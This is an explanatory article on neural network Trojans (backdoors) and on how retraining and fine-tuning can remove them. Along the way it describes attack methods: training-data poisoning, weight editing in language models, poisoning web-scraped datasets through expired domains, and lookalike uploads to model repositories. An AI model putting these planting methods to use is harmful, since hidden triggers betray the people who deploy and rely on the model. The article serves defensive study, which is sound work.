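# Retraining and fine-tuning as a defense against neural network Trojans

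## Neural network Trojans and the choices of a defender

A neural network Trojan is hidden behavior that an attacker builds into an AI model and that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. On all other inputs, the model works normally. The attacker chooses the trigger, which can be a pattern such as a colored patch in an image, an odd phrase in a text, or a topic of conversation. Many researchers call Trojans "backdoors".

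Retraining is one defense. The defender continues to train the suspect model on data free of triggers and expects the resulting changes to break the hidden behavior. This does not require finding the Trojan, and it takes far less work than building a new model.

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) gives a simple example of the threat. A company designing an access control system buys a face recognition network from a vendor instead of training its own. The vendor has trained the network to recognize the people who may enter, but also to mistake a spy for someone with access. The system admits staff as usual, but it also admits the spy. The trigger is the spy's own face, so the spy doesn't need to wear or carry anything unusual.

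### Why people use models they did not train

The company in the example buys its network because training is expensive. Liu and colleagues noted in 2017 that ResNet, an image classifier, took a few weeks to train even on the best graphics processor of the day. Some customers send the job to a cloud service, which trains the model and returns it, as *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes. Others start from an open-weight model, a trained network that its developer has published for anyone to download.

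Composer 2, a commercial programming model from the company Cursor, is a current example. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared several base models and picked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.04 trillion adjustable numbers. Cursor then continued the model's training on a large amount of data, mostly code, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. At launch the company did not mention Kimi. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the model's origin became known only after Kimi employees examined it. This does not make Kimi K2.5 suspect, but Cursor's first customers could hardly have asked about a supplier they didn't know was involved.

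The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with the leading American ones. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Cursor may now drop its Chinese models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, turned to a Chinese model in August 2026, developing a new in-house model for document review from Alibaba's open Qwen model, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S.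 businesses* (2026).

The committees worry about China in particular, but the technical problem is the same wherever the supplier is based. Someone else chose the training data and ran the training, and the buyer sees only the result.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The weights store what the network has learned. The network in Liu and colleagues' experiments classifies images of handwritten digits. It has 784 input neurons, one per pixel, 300 neurons in the middle layer and ten output neurons, one per digit, which makes 784 × 300 + 300 × 10 = 238,200 weights. The face recognition vendor ships a longer list of weights, and a person who reads through it will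 not find the Trojan.

Training sets these numbers. It begins with random weights and a set of examples with their correct answers. An error function, also called the loss, measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Liu and colleagues use the mean squared error:

$$E(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\| f(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x}_1) - \mathbf{y}_1 \|^2 + \dots + \| f(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x}_n) - \mathbf{y}_n \|^2}{2n}$$

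Here $\mathbf{w}$ stands for all the weights, and the sum has one term for each of the $n$ examples in the training set. In the first term, $f(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x}_1)$ is the network's output for the input $\mathbf{x}_1$, and $\mathbf{y}_1$ is the answer labeled correct in the training set. If the network reproduces every answer exactly, the error is zero.

The gradient of the error, written $\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} E$, gives for each weight how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves each weight the opposite way, so that the error falls. One step looks like this:

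$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

or, in symbols, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w} - \alpha \nabla_{\mathbf{w}} E(\mathbf{w})$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a number that sets how far each step moves the weights. Suppose a weight stands at 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The step takes the weight to 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. If the gradient were zero, the weight would stay at 0.50 whatever the learning rate. Training repeats the step until the weights settle.

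### How a Trojan gets in

The formula treats deliberately mislabeled examples the same as correctly labeled ones. If the vendor adds photographs of the spy to the training set and labels them with an employee's name, each training step lowers the error on those photographs along with the rest.

Liu and colleagues did the equivalent with digits, adding 864 images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts to 60,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The printed 4 was the trigger, and all 864 images carried the label the attacker wanted. The researchers trained ten networks, one for each possible label. The network with 4 as the attacker's label barely counts as an attack, because its printed 4s were labeled correctly. The poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker altered or planted, was 1.4 percent (864 of 60,864 images).

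*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that worked with far less poisoned data, at a rate of 0.005 percent, or one example in 20,000. This is the final report of TrojAI, a research program on Trojans that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started in 2019.

An honest supplier can also sell a network that contains a Trojan. Developers collect training data from the open web, and some large datasets are only lists of links to files on many different servers. When a server's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and serve altered files to everyone who still downloads from that address. Training on those files could put a Trojan in the network without the supplier's knowledge.

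An attacker can also change the weights of a finished model without tampering with its training data. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to plant a Trojan in a language model. The Trojan's success rate was often close to 100%. The attacker could then upload the altered model to a public repository under a name close to the original's, so that people download it by mistake.

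Triggers can also be limited to narrow conditions. For TrojAI, researchers built image classifiers in which a patch worked only on one class of object, only at one place in the picture or only in one color. In other models, the trigger was a color change across the whole image, such as a sepia tone. Someone trying to guess the trigger would have many patterns to try.

Neural network Trojans are so far mostly a laboratory threat. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that nobody had seen hidden triggers used in real attacks, and that trials of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

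### Why ordinary testing misses it

Before installing the face recognition network, the company will test it on clean data, meaning correctly labeled examples without the trigger. Here, these are photographs of its staff with the right names. The company can use them to measure the network's clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs it classifies correctly. The network will do well because the vendor trained it to. The company has no photograph of the spy to test and no reason to suspect there is one.

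In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the networks with a Trojan had an average clean accuracy of 97.77 percent, compared with 97.97 percent for a network without one. That is a difference of 20 mistakes on the 10,000 clean test images. A buyer would not notice it, because they would have no Trojan-free version of the network for comparison. The networks gave the printed 4s the attacker's label 99.2 percent of the time. This is the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

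A defender who set off the Trojan by chance still could not be sure it was there. If the network takes a visitor walking past the camera for an employee, that may be an ordinary mistake, since even the network without a Trojan got about one clean image in fifty wrong. False alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI program, and Reese and colleagues trace many of them to networks that simply misclassified some inputs.

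Researchers need both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to judge a defense. Wiping all the weights would lower the attack success rate, but the door would no longer open for the staff. TrojAI therefore scored defenses by multiplying the share of the attack success rate that the defense removed by the share of clean accuracy that it kept. A defense that cut attack success from 100 to 10 percent and kept 95 percent of the accuracy would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Researchers can calculate this score because they planted the Trojan and have the trigger. The company with the door doesn't have the trigger, so it can measure only clean accuracy.

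### What the defender can do

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what each side controls and knows, favors the attacker. The attacker influenced how the model was made and chose the trigger and its effect. The defender has the finished model and usually some clean data, but does not know the trigger, the attacker's aim, or whether the model has a Trojan at all. A defense that works without this knowledge is called a blind defense.

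The defender's choices come down to six, and they differ in how much access to the model they need:

- Reject the model if an inspection turns up signs of a Trojan, and look for another.
- Filter the inputs, so that anything unlike the expected data never reaches the network.
- Find the trigger, by searching for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs toward the same answer, and then train the model to answer correctly when the pattern is present.
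- Prune the network, which means removing the neurons that the Trojan appears to use.
- Retrain the model on clean data, starting from the weights it already has.
- Train a new model from scratch, starting from random weights.

Rejecting a model depends on a correct verdict, and inspections can miss Trojans. Even when the verdict is right, the buyer loses a model that may have been valuable. Filtering can block legitimate inputs along with triggers. The best filter that Liu and colleagues tried on their digits stopped 99.8 percent of the triggers, but also 12.2 percent of the legitimate images. At the company's door, that rate would mean turning away about one employee in eight. Reese and colleagues warn that changing the model always reduces its clean accuracy somewhat, and if there was no Trojan, the defender gets no benefit in return.

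Retraining and training from scratch use the same update step, and the difference lies in where they start. Write $\mathbf{w}_0$ for the starting weights and $\mathbf{g}_1, \mathbf{g}_2, \dots, \mathbf{g}_k$ for the gradients at each of $k$ steps. With a constant learning rate the final weights are

$$\mathbf{w}_k = \mathbf{w}_0 - \alpha(\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{g}_k)$$

In training from scratch, $\mathbf{w}_0$ is random, so a Trojan in the vendor's weights cannot carry over, though the new model can still acquire one if the defender's own data came from a poisoned source. In retraining, $\mathbf{w}_0$ is the vendor's weights, including the Trojan if there is one. Retraining is often called "fine-tuning" when there is little data or the learning rate is low. Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 on a very large scale to make it better at writing code.

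Liu and colleagues, who proposed retraining as a defense in 2017, valued it because it takes far fewer examples than training a new network. But retraining starts from the vendor's weights, so it removes the Trojan only if it changes the weights that cause the malicious behavior.

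## What "black box" means when the defender retrains

The company with the face recognition network can retrain it without knowing which weights cause the malicious behavior, or whether any do. Researchers sometimes call this treating the model as a black box. The phrase is confusing because in computer security a black box is usually a system that outsiders can't open, whereas a defender who retrains a model changes its weights.

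### Access and understanding

"Black box" usually describes a level of access to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access is full access, which includes reading the weights, computing gradients and fine-tuning the model. Gray-box access lies in between and might mean seeing the activity of some neurons. Neither black-box nor ordinary gray-box access allows a user to fine-tune the model.

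In its other sense, "black box" means a system whose workings people don't understand. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) calls neural networks "numerical black boxes" because people cannot make sense of the weights. A defender can have every weight and be free to edit them all, yet not know what any of them does. Retraining doesn't require this knowledge, because the update rule calculates each change from the error on the new data.

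Jin and colleagues use "black box" in two senses in their survey. They suggest treating the model as a black box and fine-tuning it on new data, which suits a defender who doesn't know what each neuron or weight means. Their table of defenses marks all eight retraining methods as white-box, but this doesn't contradict the advice, because the table concerns access to the model rather than understanding of it. Their labels for Neural Cleanse are harder to reconcile. They list it as black-box among the detection methods and as white-box among the defenses, although its search for a trigger uses gradients, which a user who can only query the model doesn't get.

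Liu and colleagues use "black box" only for a defense that does not change the network. They put an autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce its own input, in front of the digit classifier. They trained it only on clean images, so it reproduced handwritten digits well but did badly on the printed 4s that served as triggers. The autoencoder disabled 90.2 percent of the triggers and lowered average clean accuracy from 97.77 to 95.41 percent. The defender never needs to see the classifier's weights for this defense, but for retraining, they require that the defender know the weights and be able to change them.

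Other papers define these terms differently. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate Trojan defenses, reserves "white-box" for defenders who also have the original training data, so a buyer with only the weights counts as gray-box. *STEP* (2026), a paper on Trojans in audio models, places model repair under white-box access. A buyer who retrains a downloaded model could therefore be called a white-box, gray-box or black-box defender, depending on the paper. It is clearer to state whether the defender can read the weights and whether the defender can change them.

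### What a blind defense does without

A "blind" defender knows nothing about the Trojan, not even whether the model has one. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls removing a Trojan under these conditions "blind unlearning". Its method first trains the model on deliberately wrong labels.

Blind retraining still has requirements:

- Write access, meaning some way to have the weights changed.
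- Clean data resembling the inputs that the model will meet in use. For the company with the door, this means photographs of staff taken under similar conditions.
- Usually, a correct label for each example. Language models are a common exception, because they learn to predict the next word and the text itself supplies the answer.

The data also has to actually be clean. Zhu and colleagues suggest using public test collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Its digital fingerprints let users check whether anyone has altered the files.

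How much a defender knows about the Trojan is independent of how much access they have to the model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) considers a defender with examples of the trigger and another with only clean data, and gives both full access to the weights. A defender can also be blind without any access to the weights. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, counts as blind some methods that only alter the inputs. One of them makes many noisy copies of each image, runs them through the model and takes a majority vote.

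Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a blind defense using only queries can work for some tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. In one example, a program adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute 3 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 4, and has the program compute 3 + 4 = 7, then 5 − 4 = 1, then 7 + 1 = 8. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 3 + 5 gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error unlikely.

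The trick depends on the structure of addition. The machine learning proofs cover tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Face recognition has no known structure of this kind, so the company would still need to change the weights or clean the inputs.

### Targeted repair

A targeted repair begins by finding out what the Trojan responds to. Neural Cleanse does this by reconstructing the trigger. It describes a trigger as a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image $x$:

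$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each label $y_t$ that the attacker might have chosen, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the stamped images the label $y_t$. The second is small when the mask covers little of the image, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. A very large patch can push images toward almost any label. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the defender concludes that it is the Trojan's target and that the patch approximates the trigger. In a traffic sign classifier with a white square of 16 pixels as its trigger, the search returned a patch equivalent to about 15 pixels in the same place.

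To repair the model, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images while keeping the correct labels, and trained the model on this set for one pass. For comparison, they ran the same training without stamping any images, which amounts to a light blind retraining. For PubFig, a face recognition model, they used all the training data because there was so little of it. The table gives the attack success rates with the attacker's real trigger.

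| Model | Before | After training on clean images only | After training with the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

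Retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the Trojan in the first four models, where it came from poisoned training data. It worked much better on the last two, where the attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons strongly. Blind retraining might do better with more than one pass or a larger sample, but these results show how much knowing the trigger helped for the same amount of work.

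The repair depends on how accurately the defender reconstructs the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* reports that the reconstructed trigger sometimes differs from the real one, so the real one can still succeed at a considerable rate after the repair. Large triggers can also escape detection. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the 32 × 32-pixel traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, the target label no longer stood out. The search is also slow for models with many labels. It took 5.2 hours for a network that recognizes 1,283 faces, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search would take up to 17 days for their most complicated models, though they found a shortcut that saved most of that time.

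*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies this approach to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning on images with the reconstructed trigger reduced attack success to below 10 percent for every type of attack tested and kept clean accuracy within one percent of the original.

### Who is able to retrain

If the company can only query the model, sending photographs to an online service and getting names back, it cannot retrain anything, but it can try to clean the photographs before sending them. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) looks for the region of an image that causes the wrong answer and rebuilds it, without needing any clean samples. *Lite-BD* (2026) shrinks and re-enlarges the image to disrupt a trigger. If that fails, it filters out some of the image's fine or coarse detail.

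*REFINE* (2025) comes closer to retraining. The defender trains a copy to imitate the hidden model's outputs, uses the copy to learn a transformation of the inputs, and applies that transformation to the original model's inputs. This protected a hidden image classifier well in a first test, but the Trojan stayed in the classifier's weights.

**A hosted fine-tuning service** lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads data and settings, the provider trains the model, and the customer uses the result through an online interface. OpenAI offers this for its GPT models. The customer can therefore retrain a model that is a black box in both senses.

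Whether that counts as a defense depends on the provider's honesty. An honest provider whose training data someone else poisoned will retrain the model as asked, but a dishonest one can skip the training or plant a new Trojan. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the customer can't tell whether this has happened. It proposes that the provider record fingerprints of the training as it runs, so that the customer can later have randomly chosen pieces recomputed in a protected part of the provider's hardware. These checks would show that the agreed training took place, but they could miss a Trojan already in the starting weights.

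**A small adapter on frozen weights.** People who fine-tune large models often leave the original weights as they are and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If $W$ is a layer's table of weights, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where training changes only the two narrow tables $B$ and $A$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that its tables are 8 numbers wide, has 65,536.

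An adapter makes a layer behave as if its weights had changed, so a defender can use one for blind retraining. But the old weights are still there, so the adapter can only counteract the Trojan, and anyone who removes the adapter gets the original Trojaned model back. Merging the adapter and the old weights into a single table prevents this, though the change is still limited to what the adapter's small tables can express.

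Liu and colleagues ruled out retraining for networks whose maker had locked the weights or hard-coded them into a chip, and offered their autoencoder for such cases. The Taalas HC1, a recent chip described in CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), has the language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits and runs no other model, but Taalas says that users can still fine-tune it with low-rank adapters. The defender cannot merge an adapter into weights that are part of the circuit, so a Trojan in the original model would stay on the chip permanently.

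### What blindness gains and costs

A defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger is most useful against triggers that nobody thought to look for. In the access control example, the trigger is the spy's whole face. Wang and colleagues exclude cases like this from their definition of a Trojan, treating one person's face labeled as another's as ordinary data poisoning. Their method searches for a small pattern that changes the label of anyone's photograph, and this network may not contain one. The company can still try retraining on photographs of its staff, because this assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like.

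Jin and colleagues describe retraining as universal and say it needs little clean data, but they call it non-targeted and rate its effectiveness as low. The results in their own table seem more mixed. Only two of its eight retraining entries are blind: Liu and colleagues' method, at 94 percent, and a method that fine-tunes only some layers, at an average of 70 percent. Most of the others first identify poisoned examples or reconstruct triggers, and are listed at roughly 90 to 99 percent. These figures come from different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Still, 94 percent is not low, while Wang and colleagues' light retraining on clean images left four of their six Trojans almost intact. A defender who doesn't know the Trojan can't know which of these results to expect.

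The comparison with washing hands also makes retraining look better than it is, because washing clean hands does no harm. When Liu and colleagues retrained their Trojan-free network, it lost about two percentage points of clean accuracy, much like the other networks.

The company also won't learn from blind retraining whether the network had a Trojan, or whether to stop buying from the vendor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) instead tries to interpret the weights. The defender starts with a model it trusts, receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and gives a language model a one-page summary of how the weights changed. This analysis may reveal what a Trojan does, such as sending a program to the wrong web address, even when the trigger remains unknown. But it requires a trusted earlier version for comparison, and the company has only the network the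 vendor sold it.

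## Why new data might overwrite a Trojan

The case for blind retraining rests on a short argument. Liu and colleagues gave it in one sentence in 2017: retraining uses only clean data, so it may overwrite the Trojan in the weights. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The network's weights hold the Trojan.
2. The Trojan works only while those weights stay close to the values that the attacker's training gave them.
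3. Training on clean data moves those weights.
4. Nothing in the clean data maintains the Trojan, so it decays as the weights move.
5. The clean data does maintain the useful task, so the task survives.

The first premise is nearly a matter of definition. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also hide malicious behavior in a network's layout or in extra circuitry, but they leave those cases to existing methods for inspecting hardware. The other four premises are claims about what happens during training, and they may hold for some networks and triggers but not others.

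### Catastrophic forgetting

The claim that an unused Trojan decays is based on a well-known effect called catastrophic forgetting. A network trained on one task often gets worse at it when trained on another, because the new training changes weights that the first task needed. If the company with the access control system retrained its network only on photographs of new employees, the network might stop recognizing the old ones. Researchers usually regard this forgetting as a problem, but a defender hopes it will make the network forget the Trojan too.

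The update rule shows why it might. While the vendor trains the network, part of the error comes from the clean examples and part from the examples with the trigger:

$$E = E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{trigger}}$$

When the attacker trains the network, a step that lowers the loss on clean examples, $E_{\text{clean}}$, may also weaken the Trojan. The loss on trigger examples then rises, and its gradient pulls the weights back in later steps. The defender's data has no trigger examples, so retraining minimizes only $E_{\text{clean}}$, and no gradient counteracts steps that weaken the Trojan.

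Consider a single weight $w$ that serves both purposes. Suppose the clean task works best at $w = 1$, the Trojan works best at $w = 3$, and one training example in ten carries the trigger. With squared errors, the vendor's training minimizes

$$0.9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$$

and settles at $w = 1.2$. The defender's training minimizes only $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, whose gradient is $w - 1$. After $k$ steps at learning rate $\alpha$, the weight is

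$$w_k = 1 + 0.2\,(1-\alpha)^k$$

The Trojan's share starts at 0.2 and shrinks with every step. After ten steps, it is about 0.07 with a learning rate of 0.1, but still 0.18 with a learning rate of 0.01.

Forgetting is guaranteed in this example because the clean task uses the weight and works best when it is 1. If the clean task didn't use the weight, the gradient would be zero and the Trojan would remain. A real network can contain both kinds of weights.

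Retraining on the same task may also cause less forgetting than training on a new one. A network that already labels 98 percent of its clean data correctly has a small error and usually a small gradient, so its weights don't change much. Selective Amnesia avoids this problem by using wrong labels to cause forgetting deliberately, as Reese and colleagues describe.

### The 2017 experiment

Liu and colleagues tested retraining on their ten handwritten-digit classifiers, whose trigger was a printed 4. They used increasing numbers of clean images, up to 12,000, a fifth of the number in the original training set.

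The average attack success rate fell from 99.2 percent to below 10 percent once the networks had trained on more than 10,000 images, and to 5.9 percent at 12,000. Clean accuracy fell from about 98 to 96 percent, so the networks made roughly twice as many mistakes. The Trojan-free network lost about as much accuracy, so removing a Trojan did not cause the loss. Retraining preserves accuracy only on the parts of the task that the clean data covers, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller set of images did not represent handwritten digits very well.

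This very small test used one trigger, one image dataset and one network design. It measured attack success on only 152 trigger images, so 5.9 percent is about nine images per network. Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor retrained, has more than four million times as many weights as one of these classifiers. Liu and colleagues also do not give their learning rate for retraining, which mattered a great deal in later experiments.

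Retraining damaged a correct and harmless skill along with the malicious ones in the one network that had learned to label the printed 4s correctly. Before retraining, that network must have labeled at least about 92 percent of them correctly, because otherwise the ten networks could not have averaged 99.2 percent. Afterward it labeled at most about 59 percent correctly, since ten rates that average 5.9 percent add up to 59. The update rule does not distinguish harmless skills from malicious ones, and the new data contained no printed digits. Similarly, if the company retrains its network on daytime photographs of its staff, the network may get worse at recognizing them at night.

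### Does the distribution of the weights matter?

Jin and colleagues explain retraining slightly differently in their survey. Their intuition is that it changes the distribution and the functions of the weights. The distribution is how many weights lie near 0, how many near 0.1 and so on, regardless of where each one is in the network.

A network's behavior depends on where its weights sit, not only on the distribution of their values. Randomly shuffling all the weights of a digit classifier would ruin it without changing the histogram. Many networks use neurons that output zero when the sum of their weighted inputs is negative and pass a positive sum through unchanged. Doubling every weight into such a neuron and halving every weight out of it changes the histogram but not the network's answers. So a shift in the distribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for removing a Trojan.

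Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, planted a Trojan that barely changed the histogram. They used the feature extractor of the image classifier VGG16, the part that turns an image into features, which is useful for many other tasks. They trained it together with a second network that turns any picture the attacker chooses into a small patch. An image with the patch on it should produce the features of the attacker's picture. The attacker can choose a new target at any time and doesn't need to know in advance which labels the victim will use.

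Ji and colleagues report "no significant statistic difference" between the weights of the clean and Trojaned VGG16. They compared weight histograms from one clean and one Trojaned network, layer by layer, and did not name a statistical test. The histograms look alike, which is unsurprising because the attacker started with the clean network's weights and adjusted them.

Jin and colleagues list the work of Ji and colleagues among the defenses, although it describes an attack, which fine-tuning weakened but did not always remove. In Ji and colleagues' scenario, a victim uses a Trojaned feature extractor to recognize five kinds of flowers. When the victim trained only a new classifier layer, which turns the features into labels, the trigger patch worked 38.15 percent of the time, compared with 3.14 percent on a clean network. Fine-tuning the whole network raised clean accuracy from 91.56 to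 as much as 95.24 percent, but at the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, the patch still worked on 17 to 29 percent of images. A higher learning rate eliminated the Trojan but lowered accuracy. Because the victim can measure only accuracy, they would choose the lower rate and keep the Trojan.

This result counts against the idea that a Trojan depends on very precise weights. The extractor's weights changed enough to improve the network's recognition of flowers, yet the Trojan kept at least roughly half its strength.

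A Trojan can leave traces in the weights that a comparison of two histograms would miss. In the TrojAI program, teams trained detectors to tell Trojaned models from clean ones by their weights alone. The program scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen Trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reese and colleagues report that a detector using summary statistics of the weights, such as averages and extremes, reached 0.99 in each of three rounds, two on malware detection and one on reinforcement learning. It scored 0.75 on models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in a third malware round.

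In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined which features of the weights reveal a Trojan. They first compared the average size of the weights in clean and Trojaned image classifiers from one TrojAI round. The averages overlapped so much that they distinguished the two groups no better than chance. They then selected up to 1,000 individual weights that differed most reliably between the groups and trained a simple linear classifier on them. This method reached an AUC of 0.99 in the same round. It failed in the object detection round, where the test models had different triggers from the training models, with an AUC of 0.52.

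Huster and colleagues also tried sorting each layer's weights by size before training the detector. Sorting discards the weights' positions and keeps only their exact distribution. The table gives the AUC with and without sorting.

| Models | Weights in their original positions | Weights sorted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, trained from scratch | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, trained from scratch | 0.71 | 1.00 |
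| Traffic signs, trained from scratch | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI image classifiers (ResNet), fine-tuned from a shared model | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Sorting the weights helped with models trained from scratch because their neurons are in an arbitrary order. The hundredth weight in one network may serve a different function from the hundredth weight in another, so comparing them position by position is useless. Models fine-tuned from the same original keep roughly the same arrangement, so sorting their weights discarded useful information. The distribution of a layer's weights can therefore reveal a Trojan, even though the Trojan works through weights in particular positions.

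Some of those places are in the classifier layer. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found that the average weight leading to the attacker's label tends to rise while the averages for the other labels fall. Reese and colleagues explain that the network must assign this label to any image with the trigger, whatever else the image shows, so the label has to cover a much wider range of features than the others.

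A defender needs retraining to change the weights that carry the Trojan. Comparing histograms of all the weights before and after retraining doesn't show whether this has happened. The detectors don't solve this problem for a company that has bought a single network, because they learn from collections of models already known to be clean or Trojaned. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 such models.

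### Raising the learning rate

If the weights have to move further, the defender can use a higher learning rate. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case for retraining in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, and much of that case depends on the learning rate. They tested three situations in which someone might use a Trojaned image model.

The easiest case for the defender involved an encoder, a feature extractor trained on unlabeled images, to which the user adds a classifier for a new task. Sha and colleagues took an encoder with a Trojan, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and adapted it to STL10, a similar collection of larger ones. When they trained only the new classifier, the attack success rate was 99.8 percent. When they fine-tuned the whole model, it fell to 12.7 percent after one epoch (one pass through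 the training data), which is close to chance for ten labels. People often fine-tune the whole encoder anyway because it improves accuracy, so in this case the defense requires no extra work.

In the next situation, the user adapts a complete classifier to a new task by replacing its last layer and fine-tuning the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning usually weakened the Trojans but didn't always remove them. When a model trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset was adapted to CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of a Trojan triggered by a visible patch from 94.5 to 22.1 percent.

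Sha and colleagues found Trojans hardest to remove when the user deploys the model for its original task, as the company does with its face recognition network. They fine-tuned such models on a clean version of the original training data. One CIFAR-10 model had a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, and the attack still succeeded 97.8 percent of the time after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the account of forgetting above, because familiar data produces smaller errors than a new task and so changes the weights less.

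Sha and colleagues then varied the learning rate on models used for their original task. At 0.0001, attack success stayed high even after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it declined gradually over the 100 epochs, and at 0.1 the Trojan was gone within one epoch. But the higher rates also lowered clean accuracy. The researchers therefore combined high and low rates in a schedule they call super-fine-tuning:

1. Start at a base rate of 0.0003.
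2. Raise the rate steadily to 0.1, so that the large steps disrupt the Trojan.
3. Lower it to 0.0003 again, so that the small steps restore clean accuracy.
4. Repeat the rise and fall for about ten epochs.
5. Continue in the same way for the remaining epochs, but with a peak of only 0.001.

If a rise takes $T$ steps, the learning rate at step $t$ of the rise is

$$\alpha_t = 0.0003 + (0.1 - 0.0003)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

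Halfway up to its peak, the learning rate is about 0.05. At the peak, the same gradient moves a weight more than 300 times as far as it does at the base rate.

This schedule cut the attack success rate of the blended Trojan that had survived 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning from 99.8 to 8.1 percent. Clean accuracy was about 94 percent. The schedule greatly reduced attack success for all five types of Trojan that Sha and colleagues tried on models used for their original task, including one that bends the image slightly and one that generates a different trigger for each image. For the visible patch on CIFAR-10, they give the remaining attack success as 6.9, 7.3 and 0.9 percent in different passages, all low. However, an attacker who can retrain the repaired model can put the same Trojan back.

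The schedule needs a fair amount of clean data. Sha and colleagues used the entire training set in their main experiments and found that a fifth of it was usually enough. With a tenth, the blended Trojan on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 95.4 percent of the time. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the success of the blended Trojan on CIFAR-100 from 98.8 to 0.4 percent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9 to 88.1 percent on the CIFAR-10 model with the blended Trojan. A defender with little data therefore has to choose how much accuracy to risk without being able to tell whether the Trojan is gone.

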